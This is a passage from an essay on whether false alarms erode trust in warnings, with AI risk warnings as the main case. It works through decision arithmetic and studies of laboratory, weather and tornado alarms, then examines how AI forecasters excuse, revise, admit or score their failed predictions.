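Here p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss the warning would prevent, and C is the cost of the alarm. As with the $1 million delay described earlier, the two sides are equal at a probability of 1% if the loss is a hundred times the cost. On average, one in a hundred warnings at that probability would be true, and preventing that one disaster would cover the cost of the other 99 alarms. A person who gives 99 false alarms can therefore be justified in giving every one of them, although hardly anyone might still be listening by then.

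The answer also depends on whose losses count. A researcher who calls for a six-month pause in AI training loses almost nothing from it, while a company that pauses might lose its lead. The researcher can therefore be right to give the warning even if the company has no reason to follow it when it counts only its own losses.

Some invented figures show what happens when false alarms also reduce trust. Suppose a warner speaks up whenever a danger is 10% likely, which on average means nine false alarms for each true one. At first 80% of people act on the warnings, and each false alarm cuts that response by 5%. After nine of them the response is

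0.8 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 50%

Only half the audience responds to the warning that finally comes true, instead of four fifths. That is a serious loss, but if the warner had kept quiet about all ten dangers, nobody would have responded to the real one. Keeping quiet makes sense only if it preserves the audience's trust for another, bigger danger.

Suppose that a larger disaster is certain later, and that everyone who acts on a warning avoids their share of the loss. Warning people now about the 10% danger prevents an average of 0.1 × 80% = 8% of the early loss. But there is a 90% chance that the alarm is false, in which case the share of people who act on the later warning drops from 80% to 76%. On average, the early warning therefore leaves another 0.9 × 4% = 3.6% of the later loss unprevented. Silence is the better choice if the later loss is more than about 2.2 times the early one, even before counting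 any harm from the alarm itself.

If the later disaster is ten times as bad, silence is the better choice even if each false alarm reduces the response to the later warning by just over 1%, so holding back can be reasonable. But if the later disaster is only 10% likely, warning now is better, because silence would give up a real benefit to protect against something that will probably never happen. The case for silence depends on how sure the warner is about the later danger and how much a false alarm really reduces the response.

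### What a careful listener should conclude

Some loss of trust after a false alarm is reasonable. Imagine that a listener has met a new warner and can't tell which of two types they are. A careful warner's warnings come true 20% of the time, and an alarmist's 2% of the time. The listener starts with even odds. A false alarm is what a careful warner produces 80% of the time and an alarmist 98% of the time, so after one the probability that this warner is careful is

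0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98) ≈ 45%

Repeating the calculation gives the middle column below. The last column gives the chance that the next warning is true. It is the average of 20%, the chance if the warner is careful, and 2%, the chance if not, weighted by how likely each case is.

| False alarms in a row | Chance that the warner is careful | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11% |
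| 1 | 45% | 10% |
| 5 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% |

One false alarm should hardly change a listener's opinion of the warner, but ten should change it a lot. Someone who dismisses a warner after a single mistake is overreacting, unless the warner had claimed to be nearly certain. A correct warning counts for much more than a false alarm, because a careful warner is ten times as likely as a careless one to give a correct warning. If the eleventh warning came true after ten false alarms, the listener's belief that the warner is careful would rise from 12% to 57%.

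The listener can also lose most of their trust and still have good reason to act. If the harm is a hundred times worse than the trouble of responding, a warning deserves a response when it has more than a 1% chance of being true, and even a known alarmist's warning does. If the harm is only twenty times worse, the threshold is 5%, and the listener should stop responding after the eighth false alarm. Lower trust therefore doesn't have to reduce the response of people who do this calculation, but most people don't do it, so researchers have had to observe how people respond.

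### Laboratory experiments

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz set out the first large body of research on the subject. He threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm reduced the credibility of the warnings. This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, but the effect should be easiest to find in these conditions, because the same source repeated the same threat and everyone waiting for a shock would notice that it hadn't come.

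In a later experiment, reported in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. According to Lim, Liu and Egnoto's summary in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), they responded to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they thought the alarms were to be true. That is usually a poor strategy. If an alarm with a 25% chance of being true is worth answering, it is worth answering every time, and someone who answers a random quarter of such alarms will miss three quarters of the true ones.

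*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some driving-simulator studies in which drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance stayed about the same.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the experiment closest to a real public warning. In it, 354 psychology students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. To minimize expected cost, they should have salted whenever freezing was at least 20% likely. Most of them also got advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt.

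The Society for Risk Analysis's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) gives figures for the two most important groups. In one, the program followed the 20% rule and recommended salt 45 times, with 29 false alarms (64%). In the other, it was more cautious and recommended salt 56 times, with 38 false alarms (68%). The students who saw more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and earned less.

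The effect was moderate. On a six-point scale, average trust was about 2.6 with the normal number of false alarms and 2.3 with the higher number. Agreement with the program, measured against what students did without any advice, was about 9% lower. That is about 1% for each of the nine extra false alarms, much less than the invented 5%. Even this may overstate the loss of trust, because the extra advice was slightly bad. The cautious program recommended salt on 11 more nights, which cost $11,000, and prevented two more penalties, which saved $10,000. Students who ignored it on those nights may have judged the risk correctly.

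Reducing false alarms did not help much either. Slightly raising the program's threshold for recommending salt made no significant difference to compliance or to the quality of decisions. Raising it a lot made decisions worse because the program then missed freezes. At the highest threshold, it recommended salt only 15 times and missed 11 of the 18. Telling students the probability of freezing worked better than cutting false alarms.

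A 2023 online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, which Nautilus also describes, compared the effects of false alarms and missed dangers. Participants had points to spend on protection over ten seasons. When forecasts often gave false alarms, people spent less on protection than when forecasts were accurate. When forecasts often missed dangerous seasons, people spent more, whether or not the forecast contained a warning, because they no longer trusted forecasts of safety. A source that avoids false alarms by reassuring people too often can therefore also lose credibility.

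### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are the best natural test of the cry-wolf effect. About three quarters of those in the United States are false alarms, and this share, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can compare how people behave where it is high and where it is low.

The most worrying result comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Deaths are a better measure than what people tell an interviewer they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas where tornadoes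 are hard to forecast may be more dangerous for reasons their model left out.

Even this study gives little support for withholding warnings. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance notice had effects of about the same size. They concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

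For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010, within a few weeks of 17 weather events, and asked what they had actually done. People were less likely to have taken any protective action in counties with higher false-alarm ratios. The study estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action, and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

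The respondents did not seem to know how many false alarms they had lived through. Asked to rate how often false alarms happened from 1 to 10, nearly two thirds chose 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of these places had been false. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. Trainor and colleagues urge a good deal of caution about their finding. Another reason for caution is that everyone in a county shares the same official false alarm ratio, so the 804 people had at most 17 different ratios between them, and other differences between those places could have affected the result.

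In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues tested whether errors reduce trust and whether lower trust makes people less likely to respond. They used a large regional survey, which a conference summary by Ripberger and colleagues describes as covering 4,006 people in tornado-prone areas in September 2012. People who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would protect themselves in an imagined tornado. The errors people had actually experienced partly explained their beliefs about the system's accuracy. These findings fit the argument for silence, but the survey counted missed tornadoes as errors alongside false alarms, and people who already distrusted the Weather Service may have been quicker to remember its mistakes.

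Lim and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people, in the summer of 2016. On average, respondents thought that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the true figure was about 87%. Their estimates had almost no correlation with the official ratio, which also did not predict whether they said they had acted on a past warning. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, and the odds rose by about 8% for every ten percentage points.

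Fifty-eight percent of respondents also said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. Many said false alarms left them relieved and grateful. Lim and colleagues concluded that forecasters who can't decide whether to issue a tornado warning should issue it.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

The studies' findings differ partly because some researchers counted actual false alarms and others asked people about the false alarms they believed had happened.

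| Study | Where official records show more false alarms | Where people believe there are more false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No clear difference in action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | More people see the system as inaccurate | Less trust and a weaker response to an imagined warning |
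| Lim and colleagues | No clear difference in action | Slightly more protective action |

It is hard to see how unnoticed false alarms could make people distrust a warner. But people may learn from experience without keeping count, as someone stops jumping at a noisy car alarm. Alternatively, false alarms may not be responsible, and places with high false alarm ratios may have worse shelters, or weaker and shorter tornadoes that are harder to confirm. None of these tornado studies assigned people to places at random, so they can't rule this out.

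The surprising result about beliefs in the south-east may also have arisen because taking shelter makes people notice false alarms. People who spend an hour in a cupboard will remember that no tornado came, but those who ignore the siren may never find out. The questions may also have measured beliefs badly. People who said false alarms were frequent were no less likely to call the alerts accurate, which suggests they understood the questions differently from the researchers.

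The south-eastern survey was also unlikely to detect an effect of the official ratio. About 30% of its respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning had been a false alarm, and most of the rest lived in counties with high ratios. Comparing a county at 85% with one at 100% gives little evidence of what would happen at 40%. The survey also covered tornadoes that people might have experienced years before, whereas the telephone interviews took place within weeks.

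People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, which for some meant an honest mistake and for others a lie. A tornado that touches down just outside the warned area counts as a false alarm in official records, but a resident who saw it may think the warning was excellent. For reasons like this, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) argue in *False alarms and close calls* that official figures don't show how many false alarms there are.

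It also seems to matter whether people know why a false alarm happened. Mackie, reviewing research on warnings, writes that those who do will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before, and that repeated false alarms have a different effect from a single one. Breznitz devotes a chapter to whether explanations restore credibility.

Many false alarms from one source probably reduce response to its later warnings somewhat, but the evidence does not show that one or two do much harm. Laboratory studies found clear but moderate effects. The tornado studies suggest anything from a dangerous effect to none, and the one that linked false alarms to more deaths also found no benefit in issuing fewer warnings.

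### When the danger is growing

All these studies treat each warning as a separate event, like the next night's frost. But some dangers grow over time, so earlier false alarms are a poor guide to the next warning. Alexander, who graded the early AI Impacts surveys, argues this in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who insists on trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

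The arithmetic is on the doctor's side. Suppose that the fatal dose is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 2,000 mg. Each dose that does no harm rules out the part of the range below it, so the danger of each step is

| Step | Chance that this step is fatal |
|---|---|
| From nothing to 100 mg | 5% |
| From 100 to 250 mg | 8% |
| From 250 to 500 mg | 14% |
| From 500 to 1,000 mg | 33% |

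The doctor's three failed warnings are no reason to expect the fourth to fail. If someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at all these doses, their estimate of the risk rises more slowly, but it still rises from 2.5% at the first step to 14% at the last.

*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* applies this to AI. When California considered SB 1047, an AI safety bill, some opponents said that safety advocates had worried about models trained with 10²³ operations, then about models trained with 10²⁴, and had been wrong both times. Alexander replies that AI will surely become dangerous at some level of ability, but nobody knows which, so it is worth checking at each step even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

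Alexander's argument gives listeners a reason to keep taking the danger seriously, but less reason to keep trusting the person who warned of it. The doctor said only that the dose might be unsafe. If the doctor had called 100 mg almost certainly fatal, the patient would have had good reason to stop trusting the doctor's judgement, though not to assume that 1,000 mg was safe. Alexander accepts this. Suppose one theory gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step and another gives none. A listener who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5% chance of being right after three safe steps. If a warner gives a 90% chance of disaster each time, the listener should lose nearly all confidence in that warner after three safe steps.

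Alexander also limits his argument to risks that grow over time. He invents Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will set up a dictatorship if they win. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her. AI does become more capable over time, so it is more like the drug than Penny's elections. But Alexander's examples of what AI will eventually be able to do are hacking important systems and helping terrorists. A critic could agree that those dangers are growing and still think that warnings of human extinction are like Penny's.

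The argument can also be extended indefinitely, because a warner can always say that the fatal dose is a little higher. Setting a date would help. One AI safety advocate offered 2035 as the point when critics could fairly say that the movement had cried wolf.

### How far this applies to AI

No published experiment seems to have tested whether failed warnings about AI make people ignore later ones. A researcher could show one group a record that includes failed warnings and another group a record without them, then give both the same new warning and compare how many people in each group act on it. For now, the evidence has to come from weather and laboratory alarms, and AI warnings differ from these alarms in ways that could make the cry-wolf effect stronger or weaker.

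The AI disasters that people warn about are unprecedented, and so far few of the predicted dates have arrived. The counties in the south-eastern survey had about 13 tornado warnings each in five years, so residents could learn what usually follows a siren. JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led that survey, told Nautilus that people's responses to tornado alarms where tornadoes are familiar may not show how they would respond to an alarm about an unprecedented dam failure.

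Carnation, Washington, is an example of the second case. The town lies below a large dam whose warning siren went off falsely eight times in four years, starting in 2020. The first time, people fled and the roads jammed. The mayor drove to the evacuation site at each alarm and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, but the director of the local senior centre said the false alarms had left her staff better prepared. Nobody measured the response systematically, and these were accidents with the warning system (a crew working on it set off the first one), not mistaken forecasts. Still, Carnation suggests that people can stop responding after only a few false alarms, even when the danger is a 30-foot wave.

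People also dispute AI warnings in ways they don't dispute tornado warnings. Everyone in a county can find out by evening whether a tornado came, but critics and supporters still disagree about whether OpenAI was wrong to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. Many also suspect AI companies of selling something, which would make little sense as a charge against the Weather Service. This suspicion could make each failure more damaging, or it could make failures matter less, because people who have already taken sides may not change their minds whatever happens.

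Past arguments about technology are a closer comparison. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur looked back after 30 to 50 years at disputed warnings about technologies such as nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills. He asked which features, visible at the start, best separated the true warnings from the false ones, and considered who first raised the alarm, what biases its main supporters had and how the media covered it. He writes that false alarms reduce regulators' credibility, but he did not set out to measure how much less people listened after one.

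The strongest argument against staying silent is that many people give warnings about AI. Tornado warnings come from one agency, which can decide to issue fewer of them. If Paul Christiano stopped talking about an AI takeover, Evan Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton could continue, and much of the public would not judge the three separately. Suppose that ten people each give one false alarm, and that the audience blames all of them for each, with the same invented 5% cut as before. The response falls from 80% to 48%. If one of the ten stays silent, it falls to 50%, so that person has given up their own warning to keep the response two percentage points higher. Silence protects a speaker's own reputation much better where audiences tell speakers apart.

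Staying silent can damage trust too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation at the volcano La Soufrière, which people later judged justified although the feared eruption did not come, with the failures to warn at Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019, which drew lasting criticism. Waiting for better evidence works only if it arrives in time to act on. A resident of Carnation who waits for the water to appear will know the alarm is real, but may no longer be able to reach the evacuation site.

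## What forecasters do after a failed prediction, and what it costs them

Forecasters seldom go silent after a public prediction about AI fails. Many explain the failure away or move the date, some admit the error, and a few publish a score for all their predictions. The best evidence on forecasters' excuses comes from political forecasting.

### Explaining the failure away

In the 1980s Tetlock, who later ran the forecasting tournaments, watched political advisers react to the rise of Mikhail Gorbachev. According to *Ignore confident forecasters* (Brand, 2007), conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent, and liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot. Both sides found ways to explain their mistakes without changing their minds.

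Tetlock then spent almost twenty years collecting more than 82,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, which gave Tetlock probabilities he could score.

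The experts in Tetlock's book forecast badly. Collins points out in a review of the book, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, that non-experts did even worse and that simple formulas beat both. Tetlock rejects the conclusion, which people often draw, that expertise is worthless. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says that experts know less than they think about some questions and have trouble beating a simple extrapolation on others.

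Tetlock also found that better-known experts tended to be less accurate. He divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and hedge. Foxes forecast better, but the media preferred hedgehogs because they sounded more decisive, according to a chapter summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory. So journalists may have picked people whose style goes with poor forecasts, without fame making anyone a worse forecaster. The pattern also may not hold for AI, since the company leaders in Todd's comparison are very famous and did better than most.

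For some questions Tetlock checked whether experts changed their minds as much as they should have. He asked how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. An AI researcher might be 70% sure that larger models alone will produce reliable office assistants. If so, she gives an 80% chance of one by the end of 2026, and otherwise 30%. If no such assistant appears, her confidence in her theory should fall to

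(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 40%

Experts whose forecasts failed usually changed their beliefs much less than their own estimates required. This was especially true of "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. They kept their theories by explaining why the failure didn't count. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, calls two of the standard excuses "close-call" (it almost happened) and "off-on-timing" (it will happen eventually). A third excuse is that conditions changed.

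Each excuse is sometimes fair. For example, a forecaster might predict that by the end of 2026 an AI agent will run an online shop at a profit for six months without human help, and then no agent does.

A forecaster who predicted that an AI agent would make a profit for six months can reasonably say "it almost happened" if one did so for five, because anyone can see how close that is. The claim is much weaker if the forecaster says an agent would have made a profit if it hadn't given away half its stock. A forecaster who counts five months as nearly right should also admit that the prediction nearly failed if an agent barely reaches six.

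Saying "only the timing was off" is fair if an agent succeeds in 2027 and nobody needed the answer earlier. In 2018 the State of AI Report, a yearly survey of the field, predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. The report marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction would still have helped a reader in 2019 who wanted to know which issues to study. But a shopkeeper deciding whether to renew an assistant's contract for 2026 needs the right year, as did the medical students who heard Hinton's advice about radiology.

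A forecaster can fairly blame changed conditions if, for example, payment companies banned AI agents halfway through the year and the forecaster had named that as an exception. Without such a warning, whether the excuse is fair depends on how unusual the event was. The roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that private companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026. In January 2026, one of the two companies in the business paused its flights for two years to work on landing people on the Moon. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks concludes that he was too optimistic, because outside events happen all the time and usually cause delay. A forecaster can allow for such delays, even though nobody could have foreseen this particular event.

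### Moving the date

A forecaster who moves the date accepts that the deadline has passed but keeps the prediction. Musk has done this so often that any moving date can look dishonest, but an honest forecaster can do it too. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a 13% chance of arriving each year should put the chance of it arriving within five years at about 50%, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. If nothing happens for five years and the forecaster still believes in 13%, the same calculation applies to the next five years, so they could truthfully say "about five years" in 2010, 2015 and 2020.

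Their listeners should still become more doubtful. The chance of fifteen years without a breakthrough is about 12% if the forecaster's 13% a year is right, and about 63% if a sceptic's 3% a year is right. Someone who started out undecided should now favour the sceptic by about five to one, and the forecaster should also be less sure of the 13%. "I still expect it in five years" is therefore a poor answer without a reason.

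A correction is more useful before the forecast's deadline, when people can still act on it. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast that by December AI would be able to do half of the programming tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March she thought this was clearly too low, and she later said so on her blog. A company that had planned its year around her January forecast would still have had time to change its plans.

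### Why a bold forecast can pay

Excuses matter less if people reward confidence. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two invented financial advisers. Each adviser gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whom they thought more knowledgeable. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made.

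In other experiments, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), an error damaged the credibility of a confident witness more than that of an unsure one. *The Psychologist* describes one version in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident. They believed the confident witness more until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about something else they did that day, and then they believed the other one more.

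Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, explain much of the difference by how easily listeners can check. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from photographs with help from an adviser, who was either very confident (95% on average) or not (30%). In the first study, 184 people learned the correct weight after each of the first five photographs. In the second, some of the 377 participants never learned it. They then rated how credible the adviser was, out of 5:

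| What listeners knew | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser had been right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| The adviser had been wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Nothing about accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

A third group could pay for the information with lottery tickets that might win them $100. When the adviser was unconfident, 53% of these people paid at least once, compared with 35% when the adviser was confident. Confidence therefore made people less likely to discover that it was unjustified. In this group, confident advisers changed people's estimates more than unconfident ones did, whether or not they were right.

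Public predictions about AI most resemble the case where checking takes effort. To learn whether a company head was right, a reader has to find the original words, work out what they meant and wait years. The participants in these experiments also knew nothing else about their advisers, while Musk's audience knows about his rockets. Both differences probably make a wrong forecast less harmful to a famous person than the table suggests.

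How people express confidence also affects how others judge them when they turn out to be wrong. For *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues had 444 people choose a partner for a test with a cash prize. Some read statements in which one candidate claimed to have done better than the vast majority on a practice round, while the other expected to be below average. Others watched videos in which neither candidate mentioned the practice round, but one sprawled in his chair and spoke confidently while the other hunched and spoke softly. At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. Then everyone learned that both candidates had scored below average. Only 40% of the readers still wanted the confident candidate, compared with 67% of the viewers. Repeating the study with a different task,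 and then with women as the candidates, gave similar results.

Tenney and colleagues think this is because nobody can prove a posture wrong. In a further experiment, people also punished a confident manner when it clearly referred to the candidate's own score. A specific word can have the same effect as a number. Kenneth Adelman, a former US official, predicted that the Iraq war would be a "cakewalk", and one of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2018) that the word left him almost no room for denial. An AI executive who calmly describes a coming transformation on stage can benefit from seeming confident at little risk, while Amodei's "90%" gave critics something to check.

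Bold forecasters also benefit when an unlikely event they predicted happens. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and years of interest rate and inflation forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. In a summary, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that the most accurate forecasters overall were those who stayed closest to conventional wisdom. Those who made one or two spectacular correct calls got a reputation as sages, although they were wrong more often than right. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme forecasts, so they are also more likely to get an extreme event right.

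This effect can be strong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose AI makes a sudden leap in one year out of ten. Fifty forecasters predict a leap every year. Another fifty each predict one only when they have good evidence, which is once in twenty years, and they are right half the time. In a year with a leap, all fifty of the constant predictors would be right, and so would 12 or 13 of the careful ones. About four out of five of the forecasters celebrated for predicting the leap would therefore be people who predict one every year.

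This argument depends on large jumps being rare. Interest rates go up and down, but since 2021 AI has repeatedly improved faster than most forecasters expected, so anyone who predicted rapid progress each year was right several times. That is better evidence of judgment than one lucky prediction, though the successes weren't independent.

Caring about reputation doesn't always make people bolder. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model forecasters who share the same public information and also have some private evidence of their own. The honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each one is:

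honest forecast = (τ × private evidence + ν × consensus) / (τ + ν)

Here τ is the precision of the private evidence and ν is the precision of the consensus. If the consensus is that an AI milestone is ten years away, and a researcher's equally precise private evidence points to four, the honest forecast is seven years.

Now suppose the researcher mainly wants to look well informed, and the audience expects honesty. Someone who hears "seven" can work out that the private evidence pointed to four, and will later judge the researcher by how close four was to the truth. The researcher's best guess at the truth is seven, so it is better to look like someone whose evidence pointed to seven. That person would honestly forecast 8.5, so a researcher who wants a good reputation has a reason to move the forecast from seven to 8.5, closer to the consensus.

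The audience will eventually recognize this and stop taking forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become less precise, and they point out the irony that wanting to be seen as good forecasters makes people worse at forecasting. For AI, a less precise forecast might be something like "sooner than most people think".

A contest in which the most accurate forecaster takes the whole prize has the opposite effect. Many rivals will forecast about ten years, so the researcher is unlikely to win if the milestone takes that long, but few rivals will be close if it takes five. The researcher should therefore forecast less than seven years, closer to what the private evidence suggests. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of real forecasts in which unusually high forecasts tended to be too high, which fits the contest theory better.

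AI forecasters face both incentives. A professor who wants to keep the respect of colleagues has reason to stay near the consensus, while a start-up founder competing for attention has reason to be extreme. But the model assumes that forecasters don't care what people do with their forecasts, which isn't true of anyone who is raising money or campaigning for a law. The press also gives forecasters attention before the result is known, so they may gain even more from boldness than they would in a contest. *Leadership & overconfidence* (Moore and Bazerman, 2023) describes an "arms race" in politics, in which candidates try to show more confidence than their rivals.

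### Admitting the error

Researchers have tested what happens when a scientist admits that a published finding was probably wrong. A wrong finding differs from a failed prediction, but nobody seems to have run the experiment with AI forecasters.

In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to replicate a study. Some imagined that the study was their own, and others that it was a colleague's. In the scenario, the original scientist then posted a comment online, either accepting that the finding looked wrong or saying that the effect was still real. Participants answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores were worse.

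Colleagues who admitted the error scored 2.09 on average, and those who didn't scored 2.38. Admission helped, but not a lot, explaining about 6% of the variation in the ratings. It most improved people's opinions of the original finding, including whether they suspected questionable methods. It made no clear difference to social reputation, such as whether they would want to work with the scientist.

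Participants also expected worse treatment for themselves (2.87) than they gave to a colleague (2.24). Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage from a failed finding. The wording of the questions may explain some of this gap. People imagining their own failure said what "other scientists" would think, while the rest said what they themselves would think, and most people probably consider themselves fairer than their colleagues. The study had no scientist whose finding held up for comparison, so it can't show that a failure does no harm.

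Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, did include a starting point. They asked 4,786 American adults to rate the ability and ethics of a researcher who had published an interesting result, and then to rate the same researcher again after various events. The table shows how far some of the ratings moved, in standard deviations (0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate):

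| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The researcher failed to repeat it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher failed to repeat it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moved on without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

When someone else failed to repeat the result, ratings of the researcher fell, especially if the researcher criticised the new study. They rose if the researcher agreed that the original result might be wrong, or investigated why the two studies differed. Smaller samples of 428 students and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, though the psychology researchers were more forgiving of someone who simply moved on.

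Moving on without checking got the worst ratings, and it is also what most people do with their AI predictions. But participants in the experiment were told that the researcher had never checked. In real life hardly anyone notices when a pundit doesn't return to a three-year-old forecast, so pundits are seldom judged for it.

The answers may also describe ideals more than behaviour. Ebersole and colleagues asked people to compare a scientist who produces boring but certain results with one who produces exciting but uncertain results. The psychology researchers among them thought the scientist with certain results was better and more ethical, but expected the one with exciting results to find and keep a job more easily and to be more celebrated. A later paper, *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, says scientists' fears for their reputations may be partly justified.

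Admitting an error probably helps public figures less, and sometimes hurts them. The participants in both studies had no reason to want the scientist to fail. Ebersole and colleagues note that people might react differently when rival camps defend and attack a finding, as is normal in arguments about AI. Hinton's fuller admission about radiologists gave his opponents a clip to use against him. It may also have raised his standing with people who had no fixed opinion, but that would be less visible because they don't write columns about it.

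The journalist Dylan Matthews has admitted the opposite kind of mistake. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, and found most people there talking about the risks of AI. He worried in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from poor people and animals. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

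This admission is more useful than most because he explains what misled him. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He now gives much more weight to the people he had dismissed, though he calls this a blunt rule. He still doubts some of their forecasts, such as economic growth of 30% a year.

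It probably did him little harm. He had left journalism and now works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety, so his colleagues are likely to agree with him. One weakness of his new rule is that he gives examples of successful predictions by members of this community but doesn't count their failures, apart from a link to the poor record of an earlier group of futurists. He calls Cotra's forecasts for 2025 "very, very accurate", except on revenue. Cotra's own review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, was harsher. She had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark, and she wrote that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, forecasting about $17 billion against a reported $30.5 billion.

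### Scoring the whole record

Forecasters who publish a complete scorecard can't choose which of their predictions people remember. Cotra, Brooks, the State of AI Report and *AI 2027* all publish one, but they grade their own predictions.

In January 2026 Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. On 13 August, with more than four months left, she published an early check in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

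| Field | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not yet |
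| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent, much longer game | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | "Beaten in spirit" |

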